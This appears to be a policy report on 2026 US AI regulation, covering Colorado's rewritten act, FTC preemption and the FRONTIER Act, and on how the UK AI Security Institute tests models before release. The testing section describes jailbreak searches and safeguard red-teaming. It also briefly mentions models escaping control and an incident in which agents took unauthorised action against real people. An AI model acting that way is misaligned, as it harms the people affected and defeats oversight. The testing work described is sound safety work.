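| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions |
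| Duty concerning discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No special duty for AI; general discrimination law still applies |
| Internal work by deployers | Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Records kept for three years |
| Businesses with fewer than 50 full-time staff | Exempt | Not exempt |

Under the 2026 act, a deployer must notify people when they deal with a covered tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. That person can see the data used, correct factual errors and request human review. Developers must give deployers documentation on the tool's intended uses, limitations and training data. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to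 rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

The new act imposes narrower duties than the 2024 act, but it drops the exemption for small companies, so some businesses that the 2024 act exempted will have to comply. A person who loses a job opportunity because of biased software can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but the business using the software no longer has to check for bias in advance.

### Did federal pressure cause the change?

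Federal pressure probably influenced Colorado's rewrite but did not start it. Polis invited legislators to revise the original act when he signed it in 2024. In August 2025 they held a special session that delayed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026. Both events came before Trump's order.

The new approach also came before the lawsuits. Polis's working group consulted for about six months and published a draft on 17 March 2026, so it must have begun in the autumn of 2025. The draft already replaced bias audits and detailed plans for reducing discrimination with notices to consumers. xAI sued three weeks later, and the Justice Department intervened two weeks after that. The executive order came before the draft and could have influenced it, but the state was already moving in this direction.

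Colorado's leaders were also willing to change the act. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that Polis had publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weiser opposed the moratorium but was sceptical of the act, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The technology industry had been lobbying for changes since 2024.

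The best evidence for federal influence is the bill's timing and the provisions that were dropped. Legislators introduced and passed the bill within two weeks, soon after the Justice Department intervened. Priebe and Riley agree that business pressure and the working group were the main causes, but think the federal position "unmistakably" affected the speed of the final stage. They also note that the new act drops the provisions the order criticised most directly, which they say include impact assessments and risk-management programmes.

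Both points are weaker than they look. The legislative session ended in mid-May and the old act was due to take effect on 30 June, so legislators had to hurry anyway. State representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the 2024 act, told Bloomberg Government that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" on a subject like AI. The Justice Department's case may even have reduced the urgency, since Weiser had agreed not to enforce the old act if the bill failed. As for the provisions, the order criticises only Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and does not mention impact assessments or risk-management programmes.

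The Justice Department had attacked the diversity exception in Colorado's AI act, and Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the replacement omits it. The omission was not necessarily a direct concession, because the exception applied to the act's rule against algorithmic discrimination and had no purpose once legislators removed that rule.

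Other law firms also treat federal pressure as one cause among several. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the efforts to replace the act "in part" to federal pressure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) places that pressure within a wider concern about overregulation, which had also led the European Union to delay parts of its AI Act. Colorado would probably have weakened its act even without the order, though perhaps more slowly or with different details. The order gave another argument to those who already wanted a narrower act.

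The replacement has not ended the dispute. xAI's case was still open in October 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could delay the new act. Squire Patton Boggs reads the court's order as giving xAI 28 days after Colorado finishes its rules to renew its request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's account suggests that passing a replacement could also start the 28-day period. EPIC thinks some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot, meaning the court has no live dispute to decide on them, because many of the provisions they challenged are no longer in the law.

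### Can the FTC make state law give way?

The FTC also criticized the new Colorado act. It published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, and asked for comments by 31 July. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed.

The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. In the FTC's view, AI companies have led customers to expect that their systems will try to give the most accurate answer, so a company that secretly trains a model to pursue another aim deceives them. One of the FTC's examples is a model secretly trained to "correct" facts because its developer believes they reflect historical injustices. Ordinary mistakes do not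 count as deception, even when a model invents facts.

The FTC then applies this reasoning to state law. If a state makes a developer liable when its model's outputs affect some groups worse than others, the developer may alter accurate outputs to protect itself. Doing so without telling users would breach Section 5, even if the developer did it to comply with state law. FTC (2026) concludes that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The FTC relies on implied preemption because it accepts that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law.

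Disclosure is the weak point in this argument. The FTC accepts that a company may pursue aims other than accuracy if it tells users clearly, and Colorado does not require companies to keep their methods secret. A developer could therefore obey both laws by adjusting its model and telling users, which would defeat a claim that compliance with both is impossible.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that the FTC could fall back on the obstacle form of conflict preemption. The agency could argue that Colorado's law makes hidden changes more likely, because developers may find it hard to disclose every adjustment fully. The FTC's disclosure standard is also demanding. A line in the terms of service may not be enough, and Arnold & Porter doubt that a general statement of compliance with discrimination law would be either. But if no practical disclosure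 were good enough, the conflict would come largely from the FTC's own standard, and a court would have to ask whether Congress intended a general ban on deception to have that effect.

The theory also fits the new Colorado act worse than the old one, because the new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and leaves largely liability under ordinary discrimination law. The FTC says in a footnote that the revision "poses many of the same concerns", and it objects that developers may be liable for discrimination caused by their customers. Federal employment law also restricts practices with an unjustified disparate impact. If adjusting a hiring tool to avoid such an impact were deceptive, a company could face the same difficulty in obeying a federal statute.

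EPIC replies that the FTC lacks the power to preempt state AI laws in this way. Congress has passed no law displacing them and has rejected attempts to do so, and EPIC argues that a policy statement cannot give the FTC a power that Congress withheld. EPIC also disputes the claim of deception, arguing that obeying a state consumer protection law does not mislead anyone and that a company that broke such a law would be more likely to breach Section 5.

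EPIC is right about the policy statement, which describes how the FTC intends to use its powers and creates no new legal duties. But its claim that preemption must come through legislation is too strong, because binding agency rules can sometimes preempt state law too. The FTC can make rules against deceptive practices, though the procedure is slow and courts can review the result. It instead chose a policy statement, which is quicker to issue but has less legal force.

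The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, shares EPIC's objection and adds that the proposal breaches the First Amendment. In its comments, EFF (2026) argues that the FTC would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading claims by businesses, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer is more convincing for a false advertisement than for a model's answer to a disputed political question.

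The statement could still affect what companies do before any court considers it. A developer that adjusts its model to comply with Colorado's law might face an FTC investigation, while one that doesn't might face a claim under state law. EPIC believes the FTC is using this threat to discourage companies from obeying state laws. Clear disclosure to users seems the safest response, although the FTC has not said exactly how much disclosure would be enough.

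### What other states did

Colorado is the clearest example of a state narrowing its AI law after the order. The order may also have discouraged legislators from introducing bills, which would leave little evidence. But it did not stop state legislation. EPIC reports that states had introduced around 1,400 AI bills by July 2026, more than in all of 2025, though most such bills fail.

Several states also enacted substantial laws. Illinois passed its audit law seven months after the order. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that Connecticut adopted a broad AI law whose first requirements took effect on 1 October, including that employers disclose whether AI played a part in layoffs. Mills also reports that California enacted another AI law, SB 813. Even Colorado passed a separate law on chatbots in the same year that it retreated from its rules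 on discrimination.

Business groups are acting as though these laws will bind them. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent Colorado detailed comments on its draft rules in September and October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber requested at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Colorado had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber would have had less reason to negotiate over such details if it had expected a federal agency or court to remove the act soon.

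States can also act against AI companies without an AI law. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. They accused it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The suits rely on general state laws against unfair and deceptive practices, so they could continue even if the Justice Department defeated every state law written for AI.

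## What would Congress put in place of state laws?

Congress had not replaced state AI laws by early December 2026, but the proposals had changed. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to suspend most state AI laws for ten years without setting federal rules. The main House bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would instead impose federal safety duties on frontier developers and stop states from adding their own in three areas. In November 2026 one of its lead sponsors proposed letting states go further than the federal rules.

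### What California and New York require

A federal statute on frontier models would mainly affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law on independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
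|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Mainly frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they publish | A report with each new model and, for large developers, a safety framework | Similar documents |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
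| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Testing by government | Not required | Not required |

Both laws rely on the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the danger. The developer chooses its own thresholds. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but not for setting those thresholds too high. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's changes removed the ban.

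Neither state gives its officials a right to test a model. SB 53 makes developers disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none only has to say so. California officials can therefore punish a false report but have to rely on what developers tell them.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. It stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules about catastrophic risk, so legislators evidently saw some value in uniform rules within the state.

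### From a moratorium to a bill

The first attempt to displace state AI laws was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending package that the House passed in May 2025. The provision would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, notes that the provision spared only generally applicable laws and would have replaced the rest with "essentially nothing". Supporters put it in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster.

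Senate Republicans tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband funding and then by shortening it to five years. The compromise failed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because by then the supporters knew they had lost, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it.

Republicans tried again that autumn through the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language. After that attempt also failed, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, in which he asked his advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress.

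In its framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models. The proposal was narrower than the 2025 moratorium because states would have kept their general laws and their laws protecting children. But the White House advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, and it proposed few federal duties for frontier developers in place of the state laws it wanted removed.

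Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on 4 June 2026 with a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined federal safety duties and independent audits with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a 269-page text with four other sponsors, two from each party. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft covered workforce development, AI literacy, cyber-security and international standards.

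The draft would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. It would have left alone state laws on what happens once a model is deployed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's law would survive. DLA Piper's reading seems more likely because Illinois requires audits of how a company manages safety, and much of that work happens while a model is still in development.

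Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She also said it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws. That claim was too broad, since most such laws concern how companies deploy AI, and the draft would have left those in place. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

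### How the FRONTIER Act relates to the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the same six sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees that day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* describes it as an updated version of the June draft's sections on the Commerce Department, with narrower preemption and sharper rules on audits and reporting. Obernolte wants Congress to enact the White House's framework through several bills, so the rest of the draft could return separately.

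The sponsors narrowed the preemption but removed its time limit. The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of any AI model for three years. The July version, the FRONTIER Act, blocks state duties in only three areas, but ending that preemption would take a new act of Congress.

The bill also leaves out the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, calls the omission odd because members of the public, including a developer's employees, could report incidents confidentially to the government. An employee who did so would have no new federal protection against being sacked for it.

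Several critics of the draft welcomed the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected it to be hard to pass. Trahan's office collected the praise for a press release, so it is not a fair sample of opinion. Even these supporters listed flaws in the bill.

### What developers would have to do

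The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers in three tiers. Each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it. Like SB 53, the act sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Placement in the higher tiers depends on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
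|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the government; summarise the risks of its internal use of models every three months |
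| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether the company followed its own framework, while a verification organisation judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, and can recommend changes. The bill also requires the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks. This deals with the main weakness of SB 53, under which a company can write a framework that promises little and then follow it.

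A verification organisation must assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk, much as California does, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Suppose a model could speed up drug research but might also help someone make a biological weapon. The verifier would have to compare the likely medical gains with a small and very uncertain chance of mass death. The bill lets the verifier choose the method, but the government must approve the verifier's plan before granting a licence.

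A very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier, so the verifier might be tempted to please its client. The bill tries to limit this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence and requiring the government to revoke their licences if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out.

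A developer that broke these rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States would lose much of their power to write the rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue developers for penalties under the federal act.

The bill gives the rule-making and licensing powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and relies mainly on private auditors. It does not require developers to submit models for government testing, and it does not mention CAISI. The June draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute and a director to oversee its evaluations. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could still ask CAISI for help, for instance with the technical assessment that some emergency orders require.

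### What states could no longer do

Section 9(b) stops states and their local governments from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. The first is disclosure about catastrophic risks, including how a developer manages them and its test results. The second is auditing, evaluation or verification by outsiders, and the third is reporting safety incidents to government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets.

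The clause on outside evaluation would also prevent a state from creating its own version of AISI with the power to compel testing. States could not require developers to provide access to a model, its weights or its training data for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A state could still test models with their developers' consent, as AISI does. Since the bill creates no federal duty to submit to government tests, no American government would have a general right to test models without consent.

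California's lawyers could argue in court that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they existed before the federal act. The sponsors clearly intend to displace SB 53, and the bill's ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, supports their reading. But listing the displaced laws in the bill itself would settle the question better than a summary on a sponsor's website.

Timing is a more practical problem. The preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year before they had to publish federal frameworks or commission their first audits. Verification could take longer because the government would first have to license the verifiers. California could lose its power to enforce frameworks up to a year before the federal duty began. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress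 to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready.

The bill would also leave gaps that states could not fill. A frontier developer that had spent $900 million on AI in three years would have no federal duty to commission an audit, and no state could impose one. The clause on incidents goes further. It covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", so it would apparently stop a state from requiring incident reports even from a developer whose models are too small to fall under the federal act. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds, but only Congress could lower them if smaller models became dangerous.

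Four savings clauses preserve other state powers. States could continue to:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers
- regulate the businesses and people that use AI, for example through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law
- protect children from harm caused by AI systems
- set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI

These clauses would protect most of the state laws that have caused the most controversy. Colorado's act on automated decisions, for example, has little to do with catastrophic risk. The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI could probably continue, since they rest on general laws. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas.

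### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Trahan has since moved away from the preemption in her own bill. On 19 November 2026 she released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The update proposes floor preemption, which would leave stricter state rules in force. Trahan (2026) writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the update would also place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order corrections or pause models when a developer fails to control catastrophic risk.

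Three other members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. Democrat Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, likes that it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. A federal floor therefore has at least some support from Republicans who value state power.

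Incident reporting shows the difference between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and New York then shortens its own limit to 24 hours. With a federal floor, developers would have to meet New York's 24-hour limit, and the 72-hour limit would replace California's weaker 15-day limit. With a federal ceiling, New York could not enforce its 24-hour limit, and developers could take 72 hours everywhere.

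With a floor, the strictest state's rules would affect what developers do far beyond its borders. In this example, a developer would probably report every incident within 24 hours, since most incidents with a national product could affect New Yorkers. People who want a single standard would see this as proof that a floor does not provide one, while those who want stronger protection would see it as the main benefit of a floor.

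It can also be hard to tell which of two rules is stricter. The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove details from published reports to protect security. A state that demanded full publication would give the public more information, but it might help someone steal a model or get round its safeguards. If Congress set a floor, it would need to tell courts how to treat rules that differ in kind, or companies would have to wait for judges to decide.

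### The case for one national rule

Free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute have argued since before the 2025 moratorium that each additional state law raises costs by adding lawyers, paperwork and deadlines, and that small companies suffer most because they have fewer people to do the work. But nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53, or with several frontier laws at once. The number of state bills is a poor measure of that cost, since few of them concern frontier developers.

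The cost argument is also a poor fit for the FRONTIER Act. A company at the bottom of the "large" tier spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI. If complying with separate state laws cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be about 3% of its AI spending, or 0.3% for a company at the bottom of the top tier. Small businesses have more reason to worry about laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary employers and lenders, but the bill would leave those laws in place.

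A better argument is that one state should not make decisions for the whole country. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's rules can affect a customer in Ohio who had no vote on them. A catastrophe would also cross state borders. These are good reasons for Congress to legislate, and they apply more strongly to training a frontier model than to a landlord's use of screening software. Congress would still have to decide whether to set a minimum or a maximum standard.

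Federal law could also do things that states would find difficult. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because federal third-party evaluation would help the government learn more about how developers use models internally. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill's focus on a handful of leading companies. A federal agency can see classified intelligence about foreign attempts to steal models, which few state officials can see.

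The White House mainly argues that a patchwork of state rules would help China overtake the United States. Trahan replies that SB 53 has been in force since January and California is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies. That is reasonable evidence against the strongest warnings, but one light law that has applied for eleven months cannot show what several demanding and conflicting laws would do. Companies would also be unlikely to leave California over having to publish documents that some already published voluntarily.

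### The case for state laws

The most persuasive argument for state laws in 2025 was that Congress was offering nothing to replace them. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general opposed the moratorium for this reason, and 17 Republican governors also asked Congress to drop it. EPIC still makes a similar argument against the administration's attempts to override state law without a statute. The argument is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would give the largest developers heavier duties than SB 53 does.

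States have also acted faster. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, while the federal bill would allow a year after passage for some of its main duties. States can also amend their laws without having to win over Congress and the president. Trahan reports that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop either state from using such plans to impose new requirements that developers accept outside evaluation.

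Supporters of state laws also describe them as experiments from which Congress can learn. The FRONTIER Act partly supports this view. It uses California's computing threshold and closely follows that state's definition of a catastrophe, sets the same 72-hour limit as New York, and requires yearly audits, as Illinois does. But states have given Congress more ideas to copy than evidence about which ideas work. Their frontier laws are similar, New York's is not yet in force, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to tell within a year or two whether a law has prevented any.

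State laws also protect against federal neglect. The new Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for frameworks and license the verifiers, and a later administration could appoint someone who did both badly. A statute would be harder to undo than Biden's executive order was, and state attorneys general could help enforce it. But if the federal regulations were weak, states could not pass stronger rules of their own, as they could under a federal floor.

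### What the 2026 election changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Trahan takes the result as a demand for AI rules. She cites more than 40 local data-centre measures in ten states, where voters chose limits in all but one case. Those voters were probably more concerned about electricity, water and land than about the safety of frontier models. The change in control of Congress matters more than the mandate she claims.

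Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act will probably need to be reintroduced. It had moved slowly before the election. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee to consider and amend it in September. In mid-September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that progress might not be quick.

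Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, so another moratorium without federal rules has almost no chance. They will have several Democratic proposals to choose from, but the party may not agree on one. In October, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

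President Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Most bills will also need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats can attach AI rules to a bill the president wants, such as the defence bill, but he could refuse to sign it or bargain to have the rules removed.

This makes Trahan's move to a floor politically risky. Obernolte has long supported preemption, and he accepted federal safety duties in a compromise that included it. If states can add stricter rules, he and the president get much less from the deal. Democrats have little reason to accept a ceiling when they can block one and leave the state laws as they are. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

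## How does the UK institute test a model before release?

AISI asks a developer for access to a model, gives the model questions and practical tasks, tries to get round its safeguards, and reports the results to the developer, ideally before release. It begins with quick automated tests and adds slower work by specialists if the results are worrying. A high score shows that a model has at least a certain ability under the test conditions, but a low score is harder to interpret because the same model may do much better with more computing time or better tools.

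### AISI in 2026

In mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 two years earlier. It also had £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, promised it a further £120 million, nearly twice its annual funding. The money is for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

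AISI used to be part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the government decided to divide DSIT's work among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presents the move as part of a wider effort to run AI strategy from the centre of government. The move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister but gave it no new powers over developers.

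Soon afterwards, at the end of September, Jade Leung gave up the full-time job of chief technology officer at AISI and became its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung once led a team at OpenAI, and some of AISI's other senior researchers have worked for the companies whose models they test. They know how developers work, but they sometimes have to judge former colleagues' products.

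The institute studies whether AI could help people carry out cyber attacks or make chemical and biological weapons. It also tests whether models could copy themselves, manipulate people or escape human control. In October 2026 Narayan gave it a further role in developing international technical standards.

### What developers have agreed to

The published agreements between the government and developers contain few commitments on testing. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic agreed to continue its research with AISI on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. Five months later, OpenAI made a looser commitment in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). It agreed to work with the government on understanding these risks, and this work "may include" expanding its existing partnership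 with AISI.

Google DeepMind went further in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), promising AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for the memorandum's 36-month term. But the memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean access before the public or merely before other outside testers.

Microsoft partnered with AISI in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint research on how to test dangerous abilities and safeguards. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also covers an agreement with CAISI, mentions work to test the company's frontier models.

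None of the three memoranda sets a date by which AISI must receive a model, specifies which version it should get, or guarantees a minimum time for testing. Developers also decide for themselves whether to fix a problem or delay a release. The memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, but they leave room for separate binding agreements, which could contain more detailed terms.

Developers have given AISI more than the memoranda require. AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, when neither company had signed its memorandum. Google DeepMind had worked with AISI for two years before signing, including on model testing, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The memoranda therefore describe existing working relationships. These still depend on goodwill, and the memoranda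 did not prevent AISI's 17-day loss of access in September 2026.

### Choosing a model and preparing the tests

The fullest public account of how the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models dates from October 2024, so some details may have changed. AISI wrote then that it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It also tested models after release, partly to have a baseline for new ones. Ideally, it would retest a model after a major change, for example if the developer connected it to the web or outsiders found a new way to improve its performance.

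Before a model arrives, AISI's researchers write down their tasks, scoring methods and planned analysis, and draft the report. This is a form of preregistration, which scientists use to avoid choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Preparing early also saves time when a release is close. The researchers leave the final prompts open because they have to adapt them to the model.

The UK institute designs its tests around particular ways AI could cause harm. For example, to test whether a model could help an inexperienced criminal, testers should write the kind of prompts that such a person would write. An expert's prompts might get better answers, but the test would then measure a different danger.

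The automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they suggest a jump in a dangerous ability, specialists can spend another week or two adapting prompts and developing attacks by hand. The most intensive work, with full teams of experts and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks. A developer that provides a model ten days before launch therefore limits AISI mostly to its quick tests. In 2024 AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of a model, but it did not know how similar that version had to be to the released one.

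### Getting the right version

AISI wants at least two versions of a model. One is the public version, with its safeguards, and the other is a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If a model refused half the tasks in a hacking test, its score would be a poor measure of its hacking ability. That ability matters because an attacker might find a way round the refusals.

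The AI Security Institute also asks developers to let it switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular kind of task). It wants to talk to the developer's testers and see their results. The published memoranda contain no specific commitment to any of this.

AISI and the developers both have secrets to protect. AISI uses code names for companies and for each pre-deployment test, and it limits information to staff who need it. It also wants developers not to log its tests, because a company that kept the questions could train later models on them, and those models' scores would no longer mean much.

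### Questions, tasks and human comparisons

The simplest tests are sets of questions, for instance on how to solve a practical laboratory problem. AISI prefers open-ended questions to multiple choice because they reveal more about what a model knows. Another AI model marks the answers using a guide written by experts, and human experts mark some of them to check the automatic marking. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, since people do not normally use a model by asking it hundreds of exam questions.

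Agent tests are closer to real work. Testers connect the model to software, known as scaffolding, that lets it use tools, see the results and try again. The capture-the-flag exercises work this way. AISI grades its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them, from less than a year at apprentice level to typically more than ten years at expert level.

Testers run these agents in a closed environment to keep them away from real systems. AISI has been strengthening this protection since a 2026 incident in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

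Testers also need to compare a model's score with human performance. They can measure how often experts complete a task and how long they take. They can also run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others use only existing tools such as internet search. If both groups do equally well, the model adds little to the danger, even if its answers look impressive. Uplift studies take too long for AISI to run for every risk.

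The result of comparing a model with an expert depends partly on the expert's working conditions. An expert with internet access and a bonus for success will probably do better than one with neither, which would make the model look weaker.

### Elicitation and safeguard testing

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as how random the model's answers are, improve its tools or fine-tune it. They develop these methods on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. Otherwise they might tailor the set-up to the test and overestimate what the model can do elsewhere.

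Testing also risks underestimating a model's ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to measure the full extent of what a model can do. AISI may have two weeks to test a model, while a criminal group may have months to experiment with it.

Safeguard tests measure how easily someone can get harmful help from the version of a model that the public will use. In some tests, experts work through the steps of a particular crime and see where the model helps. In others, they give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it goes. They also look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for finding jailbreaks that work on many requests.

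Developers can use the testers' findings to repair their safeguards. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this as ongoing work with Anthropic and OpenAI. A safeguard result can therefore go out of date quickly, since the developer may fix the weakness or introduce another.

### Reading transcripts and measuring uncertainty

AISI reads transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test, because a pass rate cannot show why the model failed. The task may have been too hard, the model may have refused to try, or a software fault may have stopped it. AISI warns that counting such faults as failures could lead testers to underestimate a model.

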